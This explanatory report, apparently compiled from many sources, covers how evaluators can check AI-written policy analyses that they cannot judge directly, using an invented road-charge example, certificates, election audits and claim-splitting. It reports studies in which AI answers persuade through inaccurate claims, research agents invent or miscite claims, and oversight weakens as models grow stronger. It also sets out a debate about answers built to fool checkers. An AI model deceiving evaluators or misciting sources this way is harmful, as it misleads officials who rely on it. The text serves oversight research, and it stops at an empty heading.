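# Checking AI answers to public questions when nobody can judge the answers directly

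## Trusting an answer that nobody can judge directly

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, can write long analyses of public questions, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. An evaluator, such as a city council, a newsroom, a court or a single official, then has to decide whether to rely on the analysis. If the evaluator knows the subject better than the AI does, this is ordinary supervision. It is hard when the AI has read more and reasoned better about the question than anyone who must act on its answer. The evaluator can still ask whether the answer seems right, but is then judging it with weaker reasoning than the AI used to produce it.

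Evaluators can still test parts of the answer. A councillor who could never have found a source can open it and check whether it contains the figure the AI took from it. The councillor also does not need to understand a nursing shortage to discover that a cited study of it does not exist. Such checks would have caught some real failures. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the consulting firm Deloitte cited several fake studies, with real researchers' names attached, in a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents.

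### The road-charge report

Suppose that a city council asks an AI system whether to introduce a road charge. This is an invented example: no such council exists, and neither do the numbers. The AI's answer, the road-charge report, contains:

- 400 factual statements, each with a source;
- a regression (a statistical estimate of how traffic varies with road charges and other conditions) on data from 60 cities;
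- a layout of charging points, the roadside cameras that bill passing cars, supposedly the smallest that covers every way into the zone;
- a forecast that traffic in the zone will fall by 15% within a year;
- a verdict that the charge is worthwhile and fair.

The vote is next month. No councillor could have written this answer, and none can tell by reading it whether the regression suits the data or whether a smaller layout exists.

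### Why a convincing answer is weak evidence

An evaluator's feeling of being convinced is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that right answers convince the evaluator more often than wrong ones do. The strength of this evidence is the chance that the evaluator would find the answer convincing if it were right, divided by the chance that they would if it were wrong. Multiplying the prior odds that the answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after the evaluator finds it convincing, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

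*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment that can be used to estimate the ratio. High-school graduates saw an AI's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Half of the answers were wrong. When an answer came with a written argument for it, participants accepted 75% of the right answers and, as the published accuracy figures imply, about 58% of the wrong ones. That ratio of 1.3 would raise an evaluator's probability that an answer is right from 50% to 56%. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones.

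Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". This is a little harsh, since in their study the explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Showing arguments for and against the answer together worked better in one respect, as acceptance of wrong answers dropped to about 47%. With 25 people in each group, gaps of a few points may be due to chance. No group did well, with the best right about 60% of the time on a task where random guessing would get 50%.

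People learn from experience which AI to believe if somebody tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions of science, logic and probability with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In earlier conversations, the AI had always been right for some participants and always wrong for others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Participants without that feedback followed the always-right AI 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Jones and colleagues point out that people may never get this feedback on political questions, because nothing decisively resolves them.

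*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, on politics. AI systems discussed British policy with members of the public and shifted their opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between 13 groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners hardly noticed falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. The experiments tested conversations, not written reports, and most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. These limits offer little reassurance to a council that votes next month on a document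 with 400 factual statements.

The problem also seems to grow with the AI's ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) of oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. Under every method they tried, overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

### Three grounds for trust

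An evaluator may rely on an answer for three quite different reasons, and people often run them together.

Judging the conclusion means using one's own knowledge to decide whether the answer is right. An engineer who has run a road charge elsewhere may be able to judge the 15% forecast this way. The council cannot, and the experiments above suggest that its impressions of the forecast would be unreliable.

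Trusting the source means accepting an answer because of where it came from. Everyone does this constantly, since nobody has time to master every subject. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask what would justify trusting AI this way. They want demonstrated competence, along with behaviour such as honesty about the limits of the system's knowledge. They also want the AI's claims to be falsifiable, which means putting them in a form that someone could prove wrong, with a trail of evidence and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. A person can use such a trail without trusting the system that produced it, so this last requirement goes beyond trust in the source.

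Checking the output means testing what the AI delivered. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should weigh people's claims, separates verification from testimony, and the distinction applies equally well when people weigh an AI's claims. With a mathematical proof, or a demonstration whose methods are open to view, the source "adds nothing that inspection cannot provide", so a valid proof stays valid even if a liar wrote it. With testimony, it would be foolish to ignore the speaker's expertise and incentives.

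In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) show formally how a person can come to accept a claim that they could not have produced, without looking inside the AI. The person asks the AI for details and runs small checks on them, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it once enough have passed. In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with a probability of at least 1/J, however well the AI defends the schedule. One passed check is weak evidence when J is large, but passed checks add up, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the person can keep the risk of ever accepting a false claim below a level chosen in advance.

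The proof holds only if somebody knows how likely each check is to expose a false claim and how often the human checker makes mistakes. Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail because of the checker's mistake. The claim must also be definitely true or false. The claim that the schedule has no conflicts meets this condition, but a claim that a road charge is fair may not. No human took part in the accompanying simulations, so it is still unknown how reliably real officials would carry out such checks.

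In practice, these grounds for trust overlap. A council that hires a statistician to rerun the regression has checked the output, but it now has to trust the statistician. Checking the output is still the only ground available to an evaluator who can neither judge the answer nor vouch for the AI, so the rest of this report is about how much such checks can establish.

### Why a good record does not remove the need for checks

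One could reply that the AI has earned trust in the ordinary way, by being right. By late 2026, AI had performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest and had helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. On this view, a system capable of that doesn't need anyone to check its work on traffic.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, contrast such achievements with the same systems' mistakes on elementary tasks. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on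 four tries each, which requires 16 right answers out of 16. The estimates for the same five models averaged 86%.

If errors fell at random, 97% accuracy would produce 16 right answers out of 16 only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. This clustering also undermines the easiest check, which is to ask again. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so repetition would only have confirmed the mistake. Asking a different model does not reliably help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed one question about spatial relations.

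These percentages can't be used as error rates for a transport study, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But small error rates would accumulate in a transport study too. If each of the 400 statements in the road-charge report had a 98% chance of being true, the council should expect about eight false ones. The council has only this one report to judge, and it could not tell from the average which eight were false or whether the verdict depends on any of them. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, saying that a source can be reliable on average while failing to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case.

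### Why trust may be harder to build than tools

AI could make checking easier. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five tools for public reasoning. Context notes would appear beside misleading content anywhere on the internet if a large majority of readers would find them helpful. Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that persuade by misleading or that misrepresent a cited work. Reliability tracking would show how a public figure's past factual claims, predictions and promises had turned out. Tests of "epistemic virtue" would compare AI models on traits such as flattery, bias towards their makers and whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back through its citations to the original data.

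Reliability tracking and the virtue tests would give people better grounds for trusting a source. Provenance tracing would help them check an output, as would the part of rhetoric highlighting that compares a sentence with the work it cites. Forethought sees few technical obstacles. It roughly estimates that a context note on a short social media post would cost one to ten cents. It is less sure that people will adopt the tools, or that they will trust the good versions rather than the distorted ones.

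Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that this imbalance will grow. At present, the quality of the underlying models and the effort people put into building on them limit such tools. As AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. Two difficulties will remain even with faster development.

Developers need some standard of correctness. They can compare a forecasting tool's predictions with events, but they have no similar check for a tool that clarifies concepts, and may end up training it to satisfy its users instead of informing them. The result could be what Forethought calls epistemic misalignment, where a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without anyone detecting it. Public trust can also reinforce itself. People adopt the tools they trust and come to trust the tools that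 many others use, so an early tool that does not deserve its reputation can become very hard to displace, especially if it recommends itself. Forethought calls this trust lock-in.

The argument is a forecast, not a measured result. A good tool can still win trust through a public record of being right, as Forethought accepts in the case of forecasting. But a tool can build such a record only where the right answers eventually become known. Where they don't, the public is in the same position as the participants whom Jones and colleagues left without feedback, who followed the wrong adviser as readily as the right one.

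Forethought's proposed remedy is tools that outside communities can audit, with a record that could settle disputes over which ones deserve trust. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) had already treated appropriate trust as a separate task from making AI better at finding the truth. It suggested that several institutions with different political affiliations verify AI methods, so that as many people as possible have a verifier they can believe. That suggestion is appealing for a question like road charging, where opinion may divide along party lines.

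### The terms and the order of the checks

How much an evaluator can check depends heavily on what the AI provides. A checkable output is an answer that comes with material for testing it, so that someone who couldn't produce or judge the answer unaided can still check it. A certificate is evidence, supplied with the answer, that makes the answer easy to check. For one of the 400 factual statements, a page number and the quoted passage make a good certificate.

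The claim that the charge is worthwhile has no certificate of that kind, because it depends on many smaller claims about what the cameras cost, how drivers respond and what an hour of their time is worth. The evaluator can check each of these sub-claims separately. A decisive claim is a sub-claim whose falsity would overturn the conclusion. A small error in one comparison city's population probably wouldn't change the verdict, but it might change if drivers respond half as strongly as the regression implies. The unchecked remainder is whatever is still untested after every available check, and in the road-charge report it will almost certainly include the word "fair".

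The council could take the checks in this order:

1. Find the parts that are cheaper to check than to produce, such as the layout of charging points.
2. Split the rest of the argument into sub-claims.
3. Choose which sub-claims to check, with an eye to the decisive ones.
4. Rerun the regression from the original data and code, a test of computational reproducibility.
5. Try other defensible analyses of the same data, a test of robustness.
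6. Run any formal proof through a proof checker, a small program that tests each step mechanically.
7. Derive predictions, such as the 15% fall in traffic, and wait for the outcome.
8. Look for paltering, which is misleading someone by means of true statements.
9. Write down the unchecked remainder.

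## Questions whose answers are cheaper to check than to find

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it. Few people can tell at a glance which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 2,021, but anyone can multiply 43 by 47 and confirm that they do. A council can take advantage of this difference, but it first has to know which parts of the road-charge report are easier to check than to work out, and what the AI must supply to make checking them possible.

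### From NP to certificates

Computer scientists make this idea precise with two classes of problems, NP and P. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of those problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems have answers that a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly.

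Suppose a conference organiser wants to divide 200 delegates into three groups so that no two feuding delegates share a group. A division that works may be extremely hard to find, but checking it takes a single pass through the list of feuds, so it is a certificate for the answer "yes". If an AI answers that no such division exists, the organiser has nothing similar to check. The definition of NP requires evidence only for "yes", and few computer scientists expect every "no" to this kind of question to have a short proof.

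With two groups instead of three, both yes and no answers have certificates. If no division works, an odd number of delegates can be arranged in a ring so that each feuds with both neighbors. Delegates around the ring would have to alternate between the two groups, which is impossible with an odd number. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that return such evidence with every answer, in this case either the division or the ring. No valid certificate exists for a wrong answer, so a program that is faulty or built to deceive cannot supply one.

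### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that people draw too much comfort from examples like these. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so people who find that checking is easier than solving within NP are looking at problems already selected for easy checking.

Wentworth's counterexample is about computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a single word and stops will do. But checking whether a given program halts is impossible in general, because no method works for every program.

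Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this compares making an easy example with judging a hard one. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. Someone given a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would need precise instruments to judge it, but could ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts and gets one too convoluted to follow can send it back.

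Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from adversaries, because a checker has to cope with whatever arrives, including answers designed to fool it. Christiano responded by applying the asymmetry a second time. It is very hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out, and other AI systems could point out the flaws. Wentworth doubted that the apparent success of this approach is good evidence that it works, because people would mostly fail to notice its failures. Juries often seem to go wrong even though a lawyer can point out the holes in the other side's case. Another participant added that finding and fixing one flaw after another never shows that no flaws remain.

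Christiano's first reply is the more useful one for a council, because a council can send back any claim that arrives without a certificate. But this works only for claims that could have one, which excludes the claim that a charge is fair. Wentworth's worry still applies to such claims. He argues that the easily checked parts of a task are the easy ones to delegate, so the parts that are hard to check become the bottleneck. A council could confirm all 400 sources and still have no grounds for the verdict if one decisive claim is too hard to check.

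The dispute also shows why the form of a claim matters. One example is enough to show that a flaw exists, but showing that none exists means ruling out every possibility, which usually takes a lot of work. Sometimes a good certificate makes this easy, as it does for the road-charge layout.

### Twelve charging points

The AI has proposed twelve charging points, chosen from 50 possible sites. It claims that these twelve cover every way into the zone and that no smaller number would.

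A clerk can check the first claim on a road map by crossing out the twelve sites and colouring in every stretch of road that a driver could reach from outside the zone without passing one of them. If no road inside the zone gets coloured, the twelve sites cover every route in. Otherwise, the clerk has found a route on which drivers would pay nothing.

The second claim is that all of the about 37 billion ways to choose eleven sites out of 50 fail. The clerk can check this without testing each layout if the AI also supplies a list of twelve routes into the zone, no two of which pass the same possible site. A charging point can then cover at most one of the twelve routes, so any eleven points would leave at least one route free. The clerk only has to trace each route on the map, write down the sites along it and confirm that no site appears twice, which takes an afternoon.

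If the AI supplies only the layout, the claim that it is the smallest remains unchecked. The council would know that twelve points are enough, but not whether nine would be.

The council can reasonably demand the second list, because one always exists for this problem. Menger's theorem, a 1927 result about networks, implies that the smallest number of sites that cuts off the zone equals the largest number of routes that share no site. An AI that has found the smallest layout can therefore always find the matching routes. The list might not exist if the council wanted to cover only certain routes, such as the main commuter roads. Suppose there are three, where the first passes sites A and B, the second B and C, and the third A and C. Any two of these routes share a site, so no two could serve as a certificate, yet one charging point is still not enough. In such cases a missing list would not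 show that the AI was wrong, and the council would need another kind of proof.

Both checks also depend on the map. If it leaves out a back lane, the layout can pass both checks and still let drivers in free.

### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

A certificate can also settle a question about the past. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now help secure much of the internet. According to Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026), the curves under most suspicion have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime number. The standard derived b from a 20-byte number called a seed, using a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence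 agency, supplied the seeds with "no explanation or justification", according to *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the AI company that solved the puzzle of their origin.

The hash function stops anyone from picking b directly, but someone could still try seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only they knew about. People had reason to suspect the NSA of this because, as Cook notes, the agency had put a backdoor (a secret way in) into a different cryptographic standard.

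Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee said to have generated the seeds, recalled hashing a joke message along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. People searched for the sentence for years, and in 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could recover the original inputs. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, without mentioning the sentence theory, and that the model found the answer in under 30 minutes.

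The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, and not from a sentence. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) gives the details, and anyone who can program can repeat the check. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the starting number is 871696354, which is how computers record 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The seed that NIST published is the 1,842nd piece of the generator's output when that output is divided into 20-byte pieces. Valsorda wrote a separate program to confirm this before paying the bounty.

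The match cannot be luck. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even with 10,000 pieces of output for each possible starting second, there are fewer than 10¹² candidates, compared with about 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte numbers. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how Claude arrived at the answer or whether its reasoning was any good.

The origin makes a backdoor less plausible because it leaves little room for choice. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how the NSA might have planted a weakness if it could choose among 2⁷⁰ seeds (about 10²¹). Valsorda calculates that someone free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, would have had barely 2³⁰ options (about a billion). With so few options, a search for a secretly weak curve would probably have succeeded only if at least one curve in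 a billion or so had the weakness. The mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes, who studied the controversy, had already argued that outside researchers were unlikely to have gone so long without finding a weakness the NSA could exploit in this way.

Valsorda found no good explanation for why about half of the apparently suitable seeds never appeared in the standard. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that the origin of one seed from a less used family of curves is still unknown.

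A larger limit became visible within seven weeks. In early December 2026 the NSA urged operators of sensitive US systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that curves of P-256's size are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include Curve25519, a rival design that does not use the NSA's seeds. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident in interpreting the advisory because earlier guidance had already included the alternatives it recommends.

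Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA knew of such a weakness for years. The evidence is circumstantial, mainly that the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 while bringing back an older method of similar nominal strength. The seeds cannot settle this suspicion, because if all curves of that size are weak, the NSA had no need to tamper with one. Cook therefore goes too far in treating the curves as exonerated, since the check established where the seeds came from but not whether the curves are safe.

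### Auditing an election without trusting the software

Some claims rest on too much evidence to check in full, but checking a random sample is enough. Vote counting is the best-developed example. When a machine counts the votes, the losing side has strong reason to doubt the result. Inspecting the software would take experts, and even they could miss a flaw.

In 2006, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer, and John Wack of NIST proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots that voters have marked or checked themselves make this possible, because officials can compare them with the machine's count without having to prove that the software is correct.

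A risk-limiting audit uses that evidence. Officials draw ballots at random until the sample gives strong enough support for the reported winner. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. With a 5% limit, if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the reported winner won.

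Comparison audits require the least checking, but the machine must keep a record of how it read each ballot. Suppose a two-candidate election has 10,000 ballots and a reported lead of 1,000 votes, a margin of 10%. Misreading one ballot can inflate the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the reported winner a vote that belongs to the loser. If the reported winner did not win, the machine must therefore have misread at least 500 ballots, or 5%. A randomly drawn ballot then has at most a 95% chance of matching its record, and n ballots, each drawn from the full pile, have at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of all matching. This chance falls below 5% at n = 59.

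The method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012), by Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark, requires slightly more. If no discrepancy appears, officials can stop after

n = 2γ × ln(1/α) / m

ballots, where α is the risk limit, m is the margin as a share of all ballots cast, and γ is a safety factor just above 1. The safety factor allows an audit to recover after finding a ballot that the machine credited to the wrong candidate. With γ = 1.039, α = 0.05 and m = 0.10, the formula gives 62.3, so officials need 63 ballots. Discrepancies raise the number. A ballot recorded for the winner that turns out to be blank adds about 14, and one that turns out to be for the loser adds about 70.

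The size of the electorate does not appear in the formula. At the same margin, 63 ballots are enough for a town or for a country of 50 million voters. What matters is how close the result is and what the machine hands over. Without a record for each ballot, officials can still run a ballot-polling audit, in which they read a random sample and see whether the winner leads in it by enough. The sample then has to overcome the ordinary luck of the draw, which takes far more ballots. For a two-candidate election with a 5% risk limit, the numbers are:

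| Reported margin | Comparison audit, no discrepancies | Ballot-polling audit, average if the reported result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | about 150 |
| 10% | 63 | about 610 |
| 1% | 623 | about 60,000 |

The machine's records are certificates in the sense used here, and at a margin of 1% they cut the work of checking by a factor of nearly 100. They work only if officials have kept the paper ballots complete and secure, and if the records add up to the announced result. Officials must also finalize the records before anyone knows which ballots the draw will pick. Otherwise someone could correct just the records that the auditors are about to see.

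A council cannot assume that a sample of 63 is also enough for the 400 statements in the road-charge report. With a 10% margin, an election result can be wrong only if hundreds of ballots were misread, so a small sample will probably include at least one of them. But a single false statement may be enough to make the verdict on the road charge wrong, and checking only a few statements would probably miss it.

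### What makes a policy claim cheap to check

Few claims about public policy come with proofs, but some come close to these cases. A claim is easier to check when one specific thing would establish it. For example, one city and its traffic counts would be enough to show that "at least one city of our size has cut traffic with a charge." Checking that "no other policy would work as well" means searching through every alternative, unless someone finds an argument that rules them all out together, as the twelve routes do for smaller layouts.

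It also helps if people agree in advance on what counts as passing. The clerk and the AI can use the same map and list of sites. A claim that traffic fell elsewhere is harder to test if nobody has said which roads, hours and vehicles count, because an AI or its critics can then choose the definition that suits them after seeing the data.

The evidence should exist independently of the AI, as paper ballots exist independently of the counting machine. Traffic counts that another city published years ago meet this condition, but the AI's summary of them does not. Neither does a second AI's approval if that AI read only the summary. Ideally the check is also easy enough for opponents to run. People who distrusted the NSA could recompute the seeds themselves instead of trusting Anthropic or Valsorda.

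An evaluator can sometimes rewrite a claim so that it meets these conditions. Suppose the AI estimates that the cameras will cost £4 million. The council can't judge the estimate, but it can ask suppliers for a binding offer to install them at that price. Reading the offer and checking that the supplier is solvent takes much less expertise than estimating the cost. No supplier can guarantee how drivers will respond to the charge, so the council has to look at the argument behind that claim.

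## Splitting an argument into claims that can be checked

Suppose the road-charge report contains this sentence: "Road charges have cut traffic by 15% in comparable cities, so a charge here would be worth its cost and fair to residents." No single document could confirm it, because it combines a statement about past traffic with an explanation, a forecast and two value judgements. If the council splits the sentence into sub-claims, a clerk can check some of them, but a bad split can leave the council worse off than no split.

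### From one sentence to five claims

The clerk starts by finding the conclusion, that a charge here would be worth its cost and fair to residents. The rest of the sentence is meant to support it. The step marked by "so" depends on an unstated claim, that drivers here would respond much as drivers elsewhere did. Unstated claims like this belong on the list too, because an argument can fail if one of them is false, even when every stated fact is right.

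Each claim then has to make sense to someone who has never seen the report. "Traffic" could mean cars entering the zone or the total distance people drive, and "comparable cities" leaves open which cities are meant. A standalone version specifies the place, period, population and measure, so the clerk knows which counts to ask for: "In the 11 cities in the report's data that charge drivers, the number of private cars entering the zone on weekdays was on average 15% lower in the year after the charge began than in the year before."

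The next step is to match each claim to the evidence that bears on it.

| Sub-claim, in short | Kind | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Car entries fell by 15% in the 11 cities | Factual | Each city's own traffic counts |
| The charges caused the fall | Causal | Traffic in similar cities without a charge over the same months |
| A charge here would cause a similar fall | Causal | How many local drivers could travel another way |
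| The benefits would exceed the costs | Partly evaluative | Camera prices, hours saved and the value of an hour |
| The charge would be fair to residents | Evaluative | Who would pay, and a standard of fairness |

The first claim could be true and the second false, for instance if several of the cities opened tram lines in the same year. The last claim can be split again into who would pay, which is a factual question, and whether it is fair that they pay, which depends on a standard the council has to choose.

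*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties of a good split. Each sub-claim should follow from the original sentence without adding anything, make sense on its own, and be something that evidence could show to be true or false. Together, the sub-claims should cover every checkable fact in the sentence, and they should be the right size for whoever checks them.

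In their procedure, an AI notes relations such as cause and comparison before it splits a sentence into claims. Otherwise, it might keep the 15% fall and lose the claim that the charges caused it. There is no formal test for whether a split is faithful, so someone still has to compare the list of claims with the original sentence.

Splitting a text into more sub-claims does not always improve results. Magomere and colleagues compared methods using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A method that produced about 23 sub-claims per text scored 0.655 on average, and one that produced fewer than two scored 0.659. Their own method, which produced about eight, scored 0.718. The methods also differed in other ways, including the AI models behind them, so the number of sub-claims probably explains only part of the difference in scores.

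Once the claims have evidence, the clerk can label them. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses the labels supported, partly supported, contradicted and insufficient material, and a clerk could adopt its rules for applying them. The checker has to make sure the evidence matches the claim's conditions, scale, dates and denominator, so a source that reports a 15% fall in rush-hour traffic would at most partly support a claim about whole weekdays. A page that fails to open counts as insufficient material, not as a contradiction. The checker also records separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the evidence as a whole does, since a true claim can have a bad citation.

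The last step is to combine the labels on the sub-claims into a verdict on the whole sentence. Magomere and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if every sub-claim is. Suppose the clerk confirms the fall in traffic but finds suitable comparison cities for only four of the 11 and nothing about local drivers' alternatives. The sentence is then unsupported. The labels are more useful to the council than that verdict, because they show that the problem is with the two causal claims, not the traffic counts.

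### Each claim needs its own evidence

Earlier studies had reached conflicting results on whether splitting makes fact-checking more accurate. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that the effect depends on how the checker attaches evidence to the claims. They took 399 complex claims from rumours posted on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

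A fairly small language model, Qwen3-14B, then classified the original claims as true or false. In some runs its input repeated all the evidence for the whole claim after every sub-claim, and in others it included only the sentences the students had marked for each sub-claim.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim, unsplit | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with repeated evidence and correct labels | 0.587 |
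| Sub-claims with their own evidence and correct labels | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with repeated evidence and no labels | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims with their own evidence and no labels | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with repeated evidence and the model's own labels | 0.434 |
| Sub-claims with their own evidence and the model's own labels | 0.596 |

Splitting clearly helped only when each sub-claim had both its own evidence and a correct label. When the same evidence was repeated for every sub-claim, the gain was small and significant in only one of two statistical tests. When the model also had to rely on its own labels, which were often wrong, the result was much worse than without splitting. This last comparison is rough because the runs with the model's own labels seem to cover only a smaller test set. On a larger collection of claims from many subjects, splitting with repeated evidence and no labels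 lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

Even the best score in the table is poor, and a stronger model might behave differently. It is still plausible that each claim needs its own evidence. If a clerk attaches the same 60-city appendix to all five claims about the road charge, splitting the argument has not made it easier to check. The comparison with cities that had no charge needs to be given separately, with the causal claim.

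Akhter and colleagues also argue that abstaining does less damage than a confident wrong label. They compared Qwen's labels with those of a smaller, specially trained model that answered "unverified" 35% of the time, against 16% for Qwen. The smaller model scored much lower at labelling sub-claims (0.458 against 0.569). But when each sub-claim had its own evidence, the smaller model's labels led to almost the same final score as Qwen's (0.584 against 0.596).

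This is weak evidence for a general rule, since it comes from two labellers and the cautious model's final scores varied widely between runs. The cautious model also caught only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen caught 31%. A clerk should be willing to write "insufficient material", but when many claims get that label, some of them may be false.

### How often AI reports cite sources that do not support them

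AI reports usually cite sources for their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cited pages support those claims. Fourteen AI models wrote research reports, and another AI compared each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Opening a link and seeing a relevant headline is therefore a very weak check on a claim.

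Letting AI models do more research made their citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150 steps per report, the share of claims supported by the citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both. The test was also strict. The judging AI counted uncertain cases as failures, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, which may be more than the writer intended.

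Other measurements vary widely. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across AI research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and a 2026 benchmark in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

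Part of the reason is that researchers count different things. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked whether each sentence that needed a citation had one that supported it, so a sentence with no citation failed. In three leading open-source systems, 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences passed. When Hirsch and colleagues checked only the citations that the best system gave, in a separate run, about 88% were sound.

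None of these figures is an error rate for the road-charge report. But even at 94%, the most favourable of them, 24 of the report's 400 citations would not support the statements they were cited for. Those statements could still be true.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced where the errors came from. These systems divide the work among several AI agents that search, take notes and write, passing information from one to the next. In the best system, passages copied from a single document were faulty 3.8% of the time, while notes that combined several documents had errors in 70.8% of the sampled sentences. In one case, an agent invented a claim while summarising search results, and the later agents repeated it. Most of the errors in that system's final reports were missing or incomplete citations, but about 31% were statements that the agents' own material did not support.

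A quoted passage is therefore a much better certificate than an AI's summary, provided that the clerk finds it in the original document. Working from source passages may also help the AI. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the writing agent passages from the sources instead of other agents' notes, the share of properly supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, although the size of that gain is uncertain because the test used 50 questions.

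### How small errors accumulate

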